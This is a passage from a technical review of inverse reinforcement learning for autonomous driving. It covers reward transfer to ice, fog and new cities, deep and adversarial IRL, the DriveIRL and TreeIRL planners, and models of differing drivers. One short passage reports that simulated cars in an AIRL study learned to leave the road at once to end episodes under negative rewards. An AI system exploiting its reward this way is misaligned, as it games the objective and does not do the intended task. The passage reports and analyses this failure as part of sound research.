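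Some features, such as a two-second headway, are based on dry-road dynamics, so better information about grip won't make the planner leave a larger gap. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about route choice, saying that a learned reward transfers only if it reflects a stable preference and not local congestion or sensor quirks.

Fog and roadworks need different corrections. Fog has little effect on grip but hides what lies ahead. If a researcher's recordings show every car on the road, including those the driver couldn't see, cautious driving looks like a lack of interest in speed. In roadworks, cones may lead traffic across the old lane markings, so a penalty for leaving the marked lane discourages the correct path. Xu and colleagues add that in an emergency a car may reasonably go partly off the road, and comfort should then matter less than safety. A weighted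 sum can produce this behaviour only if the collision weight is large enough compared with the others, and ordinary recordings don't determine that weight.

### Tests in new places and under new dynamics

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that learned rewards may not carry over to other road geometries or traffic densities. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) report in another review, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that motion prediction models of all kinds often do much worse in settings they were not trained on.

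The comparison by Wu and colleagues is still the clearest test of a driving reward on new road layouts. On unfamiliar roads, their sampling method was almost as accurate in merging as on familiar ones, but its error in free driving more than tripled. The comparison did not cover weather or emergencies.

In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) moved a model from German motorways to highways in China and the United States. Typical speeds were 15–45 m/s in Germany and 0–25 m/s in the other two countries, so the traffic conditions changed along with the drivers. The researchers kept the part of the model they considered common to all three countries and refitted the rest, using 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data and 2.2 per cent of the American data.

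One scene from each country illustrates the result. Time to collision is the time until two cars would collide if they kept their present speeds. The refitted model's estimate of it was off by an average of 0.95 seconds in the Chinese scene and 0.92 seconds in the American one. A recurrent neural network trained on 30 per cent of the local data was off by 3.43 and 3.40 seconds.

Two scenes are not much evidence, and the comparison changes both the data and the type of model. Fitting the same IRL model to the 1.33 per cent alone would show how much the German recordings contributed. For the full datasets, Lu and colleagues report identical errors for forward speed and forward acceleration, although the units differ, so at least one figure is probably a mistake. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that a model with enough fixed structure needs little local data.

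In a test closer to the training data, Phan-Minh and colleagues trained a planner on Las Vegas data and then used it to drive a real car on the Las Vegas Strip, where it dealt with cut-ins and sudden braking by the car ahead. This was a demanding test of rare events, but it did not test the planner in a new city. A separate safety filter removed dangerous candidate trajectories before the learned reward ranked the rest, so the car's safe responses cannot be credited to the reward alone.

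*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used the same reward function to adapt driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, without any demonstrations from the new cities. The adapted policies did much better than the unchanged ones. This supports the idea of keeping the reward and changing the policy, though it doesn't show that a reward inferred from recordings would work as well.

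A learned reward's score on familiar roads poorly predicts how much reward it will lose elsewhere. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) used a driving simulation with four features and drew 100 random sets of weights, treating each as a possible estimate of a driver's true weights. For each estimate, they planned a trajectory in a training scene and another in a test scene, and calculated what share of the best possible reward each trajectory earned under the true weights. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.48 and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. The ranking of the estimates was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. They also proved that an estimate with a nearly perfect training score can score arbitrarily close to zero in some test scene.

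Zheng and colleagues tested a learned reward under changed vehicle dynamics. They wrote a reward by hand, trained simulated drivers on it, and used the resulting trajectories as demonstrations. From these they learned a reward that depends only on the state, with a separate shaping term to absorb the effects of the dynamics. They then raised the cars' maximum acceleration from 2 to 5 m/s² and their maximum braking from 4 to 5 m/s², and trained a new policy on the learned reward without new demonstrations. The table gives the average score under the hand-written reward, and values closer to zero are better. MA-GAIL is a form of adversarial imitation learning for many vehicles at once.

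| Method under the new dynamics | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Network of 16 intersections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New policy trained on the learned reward | −0.384 | −0.192 | −0.248 | −0.161 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −0.448 | −0.254 | −0.321 | −0.598 |
| Behavioural cloning, unchanged | −0.406 | −0.322 | −0.336 | −0.681 |
| New policy trained on MA-GAIL's reward | −0.483 | −0.243 | −0.337 | −0.175 |

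Keeping the reward and retraining the policy worked best everywhere, and its advantage over the unchanged policies was largest in the network. At the first intersection, however, the score fell from −0.173 under the old dynamics. Zheng and colleagues don't report what an ideal driver would score under the new dynamics, so it is unclear how much of the drop was avoidable.

The experiment also suited the method because the true reward depended mainly on speed and gap, which are part of the state, and the simulated drivers followed that reward more consistently than people would. Most importantly, the cars got better brakes, so an old policy would brake earlier than necessary. On ice, it would brake too late.

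Even a perfect copy of the hand-written reward could fail on ice, because that reward sets the minimum gap at 25 metres regardless of grip. At the speed limit of 11 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 15 metres, but if ice limits braking to 1 m/s², it needs about 60 metres.

None of these studies tested whether a reward learned from people driving on dry roads predicts how people drive on ice, in snow or in fog. Such a test would ideally follow the same drivers in both conditions, because those who choose to drive on an icy day may differ from those who stay at home.

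## Do neural-network rewards remove the restriction?

Huang and colleagues' risk feature, e^(−h) for a headway of h seconds, has a fixed shape that no weight can alter. A neural network can learn the shape as well. The smallest useful example has a single unit:

r(h) = −v · max(0, c − h).

This driver is indifferent to any headway above c seconds, and below c the discomfort grows at rate v. The data now have to determine c as well as v, but the model can describe someone who is relaxed above two seconds and very uneasy below, which the fixed curve could not. Larger networks combine many such units and can approximate almost any function of their inputs.

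### Passing the difference back through the network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train such a reward. With a weighted sum, the gradient is the human's features minus the features the model expects. With a network, the chain rule gives

gradient = Σ [μ_human(s) − μ_model(s)] × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

summed over all states s. Here μ_human(s) is how often the human visited state s, μ_model(s) is how often the model expects a visit, and θ stands for the network's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum, ∂r/∂θ is just the list of features, and the old rule returns.

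In each round of training, the network computes a reward for every state. A planner then works backwards from the goal to find the probability of each action, and the program follows those probabilities forwards from the start to count the expected visits to each state. It subtracts these from the human's visits and passes the difference back through the network. Suppose a person drove between two bollards, but the expected visits were 0.3 for the gap and 0.7 for a detour. The differences are +0.7 for the gap and −0.7 for the detour, so the update raises the reward of places that look like the gap, including in other scenes, and lowers it for places that look like the detour.

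Rare conditions are still a problem because, as with a weighted sum, a network can't learn from dry-road recordings how a wet-road input should affect the reward. The parameters that multiply this input keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the fit penalises large weights. On the first rainy day, the rain will therefore either shift the reward arbitrarily or have no effect on it.

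Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015) tested their network on small artificial problems and made 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions random to imitate an imperfect expert. The network matched the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and beat them on a new one where the features interacted in complicated ways. However, replacing a weighted sum with a network removes the guarantee that training will find the best fit, because the likelihood can then have false peaks.

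### A golf cart in Milton Keynes

A year later, *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied the method to real driving. Over one year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart more than 120 km along footpaths and cycle lanes in the English city of Milton Keynes. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and the researchers divided a 25-metre square into 25-centimetre cells. The network received the average height of the laser points in each cell, the variance of their height and whether the cell was visible. It returned a cost for each of the 10,000 cells without anyone having to define features such as bollards or kerbs.

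The learned costs matched human driving better than a carefully hand-designed cost function the team already used on its vehicles. They also kept working when the researchers introduced sensor calibration errors that made the hand-designed function fail badly.

The test was probably easier than it looks. The researchers extracted over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. These total 375 km, three times the minimum distance they report, so the trajectories must overlap heavily. Because the researchers set aside a random 5 per cent for testing, most test paths probably shared ground with training paths.

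A follow-up paper, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016), described a weakness that follows from the gradient. Where neither the human nor the planner goes, the difference in visits is zero and the network learns nothing. Where only the planner goes, the difference is negative, so the reward falls whether or not anything is in the way. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres ahead, which was how far the demonstrations reached.

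To fix this, they first trained the network to reproduce the hand-designed cost map, which has a value for every cell, and then refined it with the demonstrations. The table gives the results on urban driving. The first measure is lower when the human's path is more probable under the model, and the second is lower when the model's paths are closer to the human's.

| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Distance between paths |
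| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-designed | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Network with a random start | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Network trained first on the hand-designed map | 46.8 | 0.182 |

The first training stage was meant above all for rare obstacles. The hand-designed function treated a cell as blocked if the laser points in it spanned too large a range of heights. This rule wrongly blocked slopes, and also underpasses, where the scanner sees both floor and ceiling, while stairs could slip below the threshold. After both stages, the network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. The evidence for these cases is a handful of example images, so it is unclear how often the network got them right. But the improvement came from knowledge that engineers had written down, and the researchers did not need more recordings of stairs. (*Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable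 semantic mapping and planning*, a 2021 paper, added structure in another way, by giving the model an explicit map of its surroundings.)

### Learning from a discriminator

The method in Milton Keynes relies on a planner that can visit every cell of a grid. Adversarial methods avoid this by training a driving policy in a simulator. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy produces pairs of situations and actions as it drives. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a pair came from a human. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by giving higher rewards for pairs with a higher D. Training alternates between the two networks.

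For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

D = p_human / (p_human + p_policy),

where each p is how often that driver produces the pair. Once the policy drives exactly like the humans, D is one half everywhere. The discriminator then prefers nothing to anything else, and the researcher has a good imitation but no reward to take to another road.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) builds a reward f into the discriminator:

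D = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. When training succeeds, f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the human's own probability of that action. That is the same reward as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for an inconsistent driver, which reproduces dry-road behaviour perfectly and sends the car into the queue on a wet road.

Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced AIRL in 2017, therefore split f into two networks:

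f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. The idea is that h absorbs whatever depends on the dynamics, so that researchers can discard it and use g elsewhere.

This works under conditions that a short derivation makes visible. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state and each action has one outcome. A maximum entropy driver with long-run values V then satisfies

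log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

so g = r and h = V is a solution. If some other pair also fits, write k for h − V. Subtracting gives g(s) − r(s) = k(s) − γk(s′). The left side is the same for every action, so k must be equal in all the states that the driver can reach from s in one step. If overlaps of this kind link all the states together, k is constant, and g is the true reward plus a constant.

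Driving breaks all three conditions to some degree. Drivers dislike hard braking and sudden steering, which are actions. Adding acceleration to the state helps, but jerk remains an action. Other drivers also make the outcome of an action uncertain. In a simple model where the car's present speed fixes its next position, all the states one step ahead share that position, so k can still be any function of position. The first two failures are more serious than this last one, which is harmless on a wet road because speed determines the next position there too. Zheng and colleagues' successful test with stronger brakes mostly avoided the first failure because their hand-written reward depended mainly on speed and gap.

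### Driving tests of adversarial methods

Rahmani and colleagues credit Kuefler and colleagues with the first use of GAIL for highway driving. On NGSIM recordings, GAIL kept lanes and followed cars more realistically than behavioural cloning, especially over longer periods. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that adversarial training is often unstable, particularly with many cars, because the discriminator's output for one car depends on what all the cars around it do.

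*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL to predict how other drivers would respond to a self-driving car's plan. All the simulated cars share one learned policy and react to each other every 0.2 seconds. At an all-way stop, for example, the program can compare the outcome if the self-driving car turns first with the outcome if it brakes for five seconds.

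They trained and tested the policy on 931 minutes of recordings from the 11 locations in the INTERACTION dataset. The table gives averages over seven training runs for predictions ten seconds ahead.

| Method | Position error | Cars that collided | Cars that left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| AIRL | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

AIRL predicted positions only about 5 per cent better than the cloned policy but had one-sixteenth as many collisions. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this robustness to practice in simulation, which the cloned policy never had, so the comparison doesn't show what the learned reward contributed. It also doesn't test transfer, because the training and test recordings came from the same locations and the discriminator scores actions directly, without the separate reward term g and shaping term h.

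In the original AIRL formula, the policy's reward was usually negative, so the simulated cars learned to leave the road at once to end the episode. The researchers corrected this by adding 5 points per step. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best when all episodes are equally long, but here it favored staying on the road because longer drives collected more points. With their discount factor of 0.95, a long drive is then worth up to 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 points more than an immediate exit. If collisions also ended episodes during training, as they did in the tests, this hand-set constant also penalized collisions.

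### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional gave the network a smaller role, using the learned reward only to rank trajectories that pass a safety filter. Their planner, DriveIRL, first generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories that follow the planned route with constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². The filter keeps a candidate only if the car could follow it for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s², and still stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s².

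That reward uses six groups of hand-chosen features: time to collision, speed and distance relative to the car ahead, maximum jerk, maximum sideways acceleration, consistency with the past second of driving, and compliance with the speed limit. A small network processes each group, and an attention layer lets each group's score depend on the other groups. The final reward is still a weighted sum of the six scores, each between −1 and 1, but how each score varies with the features is now learned. The reward also applies to the whole trajectory at once, so a single harsh jerk can count for more than the same discomfort spread over several seconds.

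When fitting the network with the maximum entropy formula, the researchers multiplied each scene's contribution by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives to the human's choice. This factor is 0.01 when P is 90 per cent and 0.81 when P is 10 per cent. The weighting makes unusual scenes count for more, but it can't supply scenes that are missing from the data.

They compared the planner with two simple rules on 3,000 simulated test scenes. The Intelligent Driver Model is the car-following formula that Huang and colleagues used for surrounding traffic.

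| Planner | Distance from human driving | Collisions | Tailgating | Comfort score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward and filter | 2.20 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 |
| Learned reward only | 2.35 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.48 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 3.96 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 |

The learned reward roughly halved the distance from human driving. It was only slightly safer than a formula from the year 2000, with about 9 collisions in 3,000 scenes (0.3 per cent) compared with about 15 (0.5 per cent). The other cars followed their recorded paths and didn't react, so some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road.

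Hand-made features mattered more. In a separate set of 1,000 scenes, removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. Feeding all the features into one ordinary network, without the separate processing, raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

On the Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver intervened twice because of unwanted behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles and had no such interventions. In both tests, the driver also had to take over in places such as construction zones. The tests were too short to show that the filter helped. At a steady rate of two interventions per 8.8 miles, a 6.9-mile drive would have none about one time in five.

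### TreeIRL and where the safety comes from

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence on this question in *TreeIRL*, which describes a later Motional planner. They observed that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerate or brake too much for the scene, and that the filter sometimes rejects all of them. They replaced the fixed list with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

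The search chooses among five levels of jerk every half second for eight seconds, which allows 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, sequences. That is too many to try, so it builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. In each round, it starts from the present state and follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new state. It estimates that state's value by simulating the rest of the trajectory with the Intelligent Driver Model, then updates the scores along the path. After 400 rounds, which take about 10 milliseconds, it keeps the 100 most promising trajectories. A network trained by maximum entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like one.

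The scores inside the tree come from a hand-written weighted sum, with a weight of 10 on collisions and on leaving too small a gap, 0.2 on acceleration, 0.1 on departures from the speed limit and 0.05 on jerk. TreeIRL therefore has two rewards, and the hand-written one determines which options the learned one scores.

Tomov and colleagues drove four versions on public roads in Las Vegas. The takeover counts below are the miles driven divided by the reported miles per takeover. The last column comes from 134 simulated scenes in which another car cut in sharply.

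| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Collisions in simulated cut-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveIRL, no filter | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 | 34% |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 | 16% |
| Tree search, no learned reward | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 | 31% |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 | 19% |

On the road, the vehicle drove about five times as far between takeovers using the search with its hand-written reward as it did using the learned reward alone. Adding a filter to the learned reward produced a similar gain. Most of the safety therefore came from the parts engineers specified.

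With the learned reward, the search went 2.3 times as far between takeovers and had fewer collisions in simulation. Treating takeovers as independent events gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.1 to 4.7 for that ratio. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both versions used the same software to smooth their trajectories, while the DriveIRL versions used another program. Part of the gain may come from a smoother ride, since a safety driver may take over sooner from a car that jerks. The testers noted jerky driving every 2.8 miles with the search alone and every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL. When the researchers replayed the takeovers in simulation, they found that many were not needed to prevent a collision.

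The paper describes TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That figure fits only failures to respond to the car ahead, of which DriveIRL had 25 and TreeIRL none. The improvement across all safety takeovers is about twelvefold. TreeIRL was also tested only on following a lane and the traffic in it, so the results don't cover lane changes.

### Does a maximum entropy reward mean anything away from the data?

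DriveIRL and TreeIRL use the learned reward only to rank sensible trajectories. A planner that used that reward to search for its own trajectories would need useful values everywhere. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum entropy methods often fail to provide them. A reward can make the demonstrations probable by scoring the human's path highly and everything else poorly, without representing what the human was trying to do.

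They illustrate this with a task in which a point has to reach the centre of a square. Four demonstrations approach from different directions, forming an X. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X and low elsewhere. This reward gave a new learner starting between the arms almost no indication of which way to go. The phantom obstacles 13 metres ahead of the golf cart have a similar cause.

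BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the behaviour it produces. An inner loop improves a policy by reinforcement learning under the current reward. An outer loop compares the policy's actions with the human's in the demonstrated states, and computes how a small change in the reward would have altered the policy and so reduced the error. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to guide it back from states the human never visited.

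In the square, a new policy trained from unfamiliar starting points ended with an error of 0.04 under BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 under AIRL's and 0.36 under a maximum entropy reward with an exactly computed partition function. But the AIRL and maximum entropy results varied widely across three runs, and AIRL's error fell to 0.08 with three times as much training. AIRL's reward did peak near the goal, but the policy took much longer to find it. When Szot and colleagues put an obstacle in the way, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.79 for BC-IRL and 0.83 for exact maximum entropy.

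The researchers ran a harder test on a simulated robot arm. They gave it 100 demonstrations of reaching for targets inside a 20-centimetre cube, then enlarged the cube. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

| What the researchers transferred | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL's reward, new policy | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, new policy | 94% | 34% |
| GAIL's policy | 58% | 37% |
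| Behavioural cloning's policy | 56% | 35% |

AIRL's reward transferred far better than copied actions after a moderate change, but no better after a large one. More data did not help AIRL, which succeeded in the largest cube 42 per cent of the time with 5 demonstrations and 38 per cent with 100.

Szot and colleagues did not test BC-IRL on driving. Their tests changed the starting points and targets but not the dynamics, so the results don't show what would happen on ice. Szot and colleagues also limit their objection to rewards without hand-designed features. A penalty on short headways is defined even at headways that nobody drove, because someone chose a feature that covers them. A network that receives raw laser points lacks such a feature. On the obstacle task, a simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than the one BC-IRL learned.

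### Where the assumptions went

Neural networks do remove the fixed feature shapes, and sometimes the hand-chosen features. In each system, though, people supplied structure somewhere else.

| System | What the network learned | What people still specified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues' golf cart | A cost for each cell, from laser data | The grid and its moves, and later a cost map to start from |
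| Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulator | A driving policy and a score for each action | The vehicle model, the routes and a bonus for staying on the road |
| DriveIRL | The shape and combination of six feature scores | The features, the candidates and the filter |
| TreeIRL | A ranking of 100 trajectories | The search, with its own weighted reward |

All four still fit one reward to all drivers. Wulfmeier and colleagues chose this because they wanted to learn the pattern common to their 13 drivers.

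Neural-network rewards need much more data. TreeIRL's network took more than a thousand hours of driving, while a linear reward can be learned from minutes. Engineers also can no longer read a preference directly off a weight. They can view the golf cart's costs as a picture and see which of DriveIRL's six scores ruled out a trajectory, but they can't easily tell why the network produced that score.

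Structure outside the network can be wrong on an unusual road too. DriveIRL's filter assumes that the car can brake at 2.5 m/s². At 11 m/s (40 km/h), a car that continues for one second and then brakes at that rate stops in about 35 metres. If ice limits it to 1 m/s², it needs about 72 metres. The filter would therefore approve an approach to a stationary queue 40 metres away, and the car would crash into it. There is no reason to expect the learned reward to correct this, because it was trained without data from icy roads. But an engineer can find and replace the filter's one wrong number once the car can measure its grip, whereas the same mistake inside a network would be spread over tens of thousands of parameters, and correcting it would take recordings from icy roads.

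## Can the reward differ between drivers and situations?

Even a flexible reward function has to average over drivers who want different things. Suppose drivers joining a motorway can choose a gap of one, two or three seconds in the traffic. Larger gaps are safer but take longer to find, and a single weight on gap size represents this trade-off. A cautious driver has a weight of +2 and an assertive driver has a weight of −2. The last column shows the result of fitting one maximum entropy reward to equal numbers of choices from both.

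| Gap | Cautious driver | Assertive driver | Both together | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 2% | 87% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 seconds | 12% | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| 3 seconds | 87% | 2% | 44% | 33% |

The average gap is two seconds, and a weight of zero reproduces it. The shared reward therefore describes a driver who doesn't care about the gap, and it predicts the two-second gap almost three times as often as either driver chooses it. More recordings of the same mix of drivers would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

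A neural network could match the combined percentages by giving the two-second gap a lower score than the other two, but it would describe neither driver. After a driver chooses a three-second gap, the odds are about 55 to 1 that this is the cautious driver, and the chance of another three-second gap is about 85 per cent. The network will still predict 44 per cent unless its inputs include the driver's earlier choices.

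### Several types of driver

One remedy is to assume a few types of driver, each with its own reward. If type k has weights w_k and makes up a share ψ_k of all drivers, the probability that a driver with recordings D belongs to it is

β_k = ψ_k P(D | w_k) / Σⱼ ψⱼ P(D | wⱼ).

Fitting alternates between two steps. The program first calculates these probabilities for every driver under the current rewards. It then refits each type's reward, multiplying each driver's contribution to the gradient by β_k, and sets ψ_k to the average β_k.

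Fitting a mixture of driver types works best with several choices from each driver. If a camera records only one merge per driver, the motorway example provides two independent percentages, but a mixture of two types has three unknowns: two weights and the share of cautious drivers. With two merges per driver and enough drivers, the data determine all three. The researcher also has to choose the number of types, and each additional type leaves less data for the others.

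Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, objects that a mixture yields a collection of rewards but no rule for choosing which one a self-driving car should use. Koev lets the designer choose in advance. Two hand-written scores rate every moment of driving. The individual score rewards progress and speed and penalises collisions, while the social score rises when the car yields to nearby traffic and falls when it forces others to brake. A target angle α combines them:

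R_target = cos α × individual score + sin α × social score.

At 0° only the car's own progress counts, and at 90° only its effect on others. The learning algorithm, IQ-Learn, estimates the long-run value of each action and derives a reward r from those values. Koev adds a penalty on (r − λR_target)², where λ scales the target. The penalty makes the fit favour a reward close to the designer's target among the many that are compatible with the mixed recordings.

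Koev trained simulated experts at 0° (egoistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic), and mixed their demonstrations in equal parts. The table shows how the experts and the learned policies drove through a simulated intersection.

| Policy | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% | 28 km/h |
| Learned, egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% | 20 km/h |
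| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% | 16 km/h |
| Learned, prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% | 16 km/h |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% | 6 km/h |
| Learned, altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% | 4 km/h |
| Learned, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% | 10 km/h |

Without a target, the learned policy resembled none of the experts, and it ran out of time nearly twice as often as they did on average. In a simpler grid world, it stopped before the intersection and never crossed, even with no traffic.

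The target clearly changed how the car drove. Koev also takes the prosocial policy's lower collision rate, 23 per cent against the expert's 25, as evidence that it learned driving skills from the whole mixture, but the difference is no larger than the variation between test runs. More seriously, Koev had trained the experts directly on the same hand-written scores, without demonstrations, and the egoistic expert arrived more often than its learned counterpart with no more collisions. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can steer a reward learned from mixed data, but not that the demonstrations added anything useful to the scores. It also did not include human drivers or compare the method with a mixture model.

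### One driver, many cost functions

A person may follow closely on one stretch of road and leave a larger gap on the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, 2021) captures this variation by fitting a separate cost function to every three seconds of driving. One person in a driving simulator followed another car through nine scenarios, 30 times each. The researchers sorted the three-second segments into steady following, unsteady following and free driving. They fitted three or four weights to each segment, then a joint probability distribution to all the weights in each group. To simulate the driver, their program draws weights from the distribution and plans with them.

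They trained on 25 runs of each scenario and tested on the other five. Compared with a single cost function, the average error in speed fell from 1.88 to 1.43 m/s and the error in acceleration from 0.77 to 0.56 m/s². However, these errors measure the distance from the driver's average run, so they don't show whether the simulated runs vary as much as the real ones. Capturing that variation was the reason for learning a distribution.

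Each set of weights is also estimated from only three one-second pieces of driving. Estimates from so little data would scatter widely even if the driver's preferences never changed. The fitted distribution therefore mixes real variation with estimation error, and Ozkan and colleagues don't separate the two. Their 30 repetitions of each scenario would be good data for trying to separate them.

### Updating a belief about one driver

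A distribution covers how a driver might behave, but a self-driving car has to know which weights apply to the driver in front of it now. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate a single number for each nearby driver, an angle that balances the driver's own reward against that of others, much like Koev's target. After each new stretch of observed driving, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in α ∝ old belief in α × P(observed driving | α).

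When there is only one unknown, a few seconds of driving can reveal a lot. In the motorway example, a three-second gap multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious type by 55, while a two-second gap leaves them unchanged. If the two types had weights of +0.5 and −0.5, a three-second gap would multiply the odds by only 2.7.

The program estimates the angle from three seconds of motion and passes it to a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into trajectories step by step. The diffusion model also receives the self-driving car's planned path. On the American NGSIM recordings, the error five seconds ahead was 2.85 metres, compared with 3.33 for the best competing model, and on German motorways it was 1.04 metres compared with 1.75. The planned path and the diffusion model itself probably account for part of these gains. Zhou and colleagues report that updating the angle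 improved accuracy when they tested the components separately.

Their example raises doubts about what the angle measures. As one car slowed to merge in front of another, the estimate for the second driver rose from about 0° to 135°, then fell to about 22° after the merge. At 135° a driver's own reward has a negative weight, which would mean the driver wants to be worse off. The changes also conflict with the method's assumption that the angle stays constant during a short interaction. A simpler explanation is that this driver was moving slowly in traffic and happened to leave room, so the estimate reflected the situation as well as the person.

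Updating an entire neural-network cost is harder, because the partition function is a sum inside a logarithm, so new data can't be included by adding another term to the logarithm. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise an upper bound that is an ordinary sum, so they can update the network after every new observation. They tested this on standard benchmark tasks, not on driving. A few seconds of data from one driver would in any case barely constrain most of a network's parameters.

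### Separate rewards for separate manoeuvres

If preferences depend on the manoeuvre, a model can have a separate set of weights for each one. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a driver merging into a lane in front of or behind another car. They suggest that someone merging behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. The model first gives a probability to each decision d, then to each trajectory that carries it out:

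P(ζ) = Σ_d P(d) P(ζ | d).

Sun and colleagues divided the demonstrations by decision and fitted a weighted sum to each group using the Laplace approximation. That approximation can't explain why a driver went first instead of yielding, so they used a second reward for this choice. One of its two features is the lowest cost available under each decision, and the other describes the direction in which the car passes its neighbour. They report accurate predictions of both the decision and the trajectory in a ramp-merging case. In 2026, Rahmani and colleagues still listed layered rewards of this kind as a direction for future work.

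Dividing the data by manoeuvre leaves few examples of the manoeuvres that drivers seldom choose. It can also mix the effect of the manoeuvre with the effect of the driver. If assertive drivers usually merge in front, the weights for merging in front mostly describe assertive drivers, and may be wrong for a cautious driver who has to merge in front because the lane is ending.

### Weights that depend on the scene

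Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, update the reward weights during a drive instead of relying on a fixed list of manoeuvres. Their planner, developed at Volkswagen, repeatedly samples many possible trajectories. A neural network receives 15 features and the steering and acceleration commands of every sampled trajectory, and returns 15 reward weights for the next round of planning. The reward is still a weighted sum, so engineers can inspect its weights at any moment. They train the network by passing the usual feature difference back through it.

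They recorded three drives on a route through central Hamburg and used separate segments for training and testing. They compared the network with a mixture of linear rewards and with linear rewards fitted separately to each type of situation. The table shows how far the network's chosen trajectories were from human driving, relative to those two alternatives.

| Situation | Compared with the mixture | Compared with a reward for that situation |
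| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp turns | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping and starting at lights | About equal | 13% closer |
| Following a lane | Further away | Further away |

The network mostly performed as well as rewards based on advance knowledge of the situation. It did worse in the simplest situation, where its weights varied more than the task required. *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (Rosbach, 2024) describes later work that added attention mechanisms to keep behaviour consistent from one planning round to the next.

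The Hamburg test was limited to fixed surroundings, because the researchers had switched off the prediction of other road users' intentions.

### Learning a starting point from related tasks

Meta-learning uses many related tasks to prepare a model for a new one. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns initial parameters that need only a few training steps to produce a suitable reward, which keeps the model from overfitting to a handful of demonstrations. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) instead condition the reward on a hidden variable that identifies the task, and infer the reward of a similar new task from one demonstration. Their experiments were on simulated control tasks, not driving.

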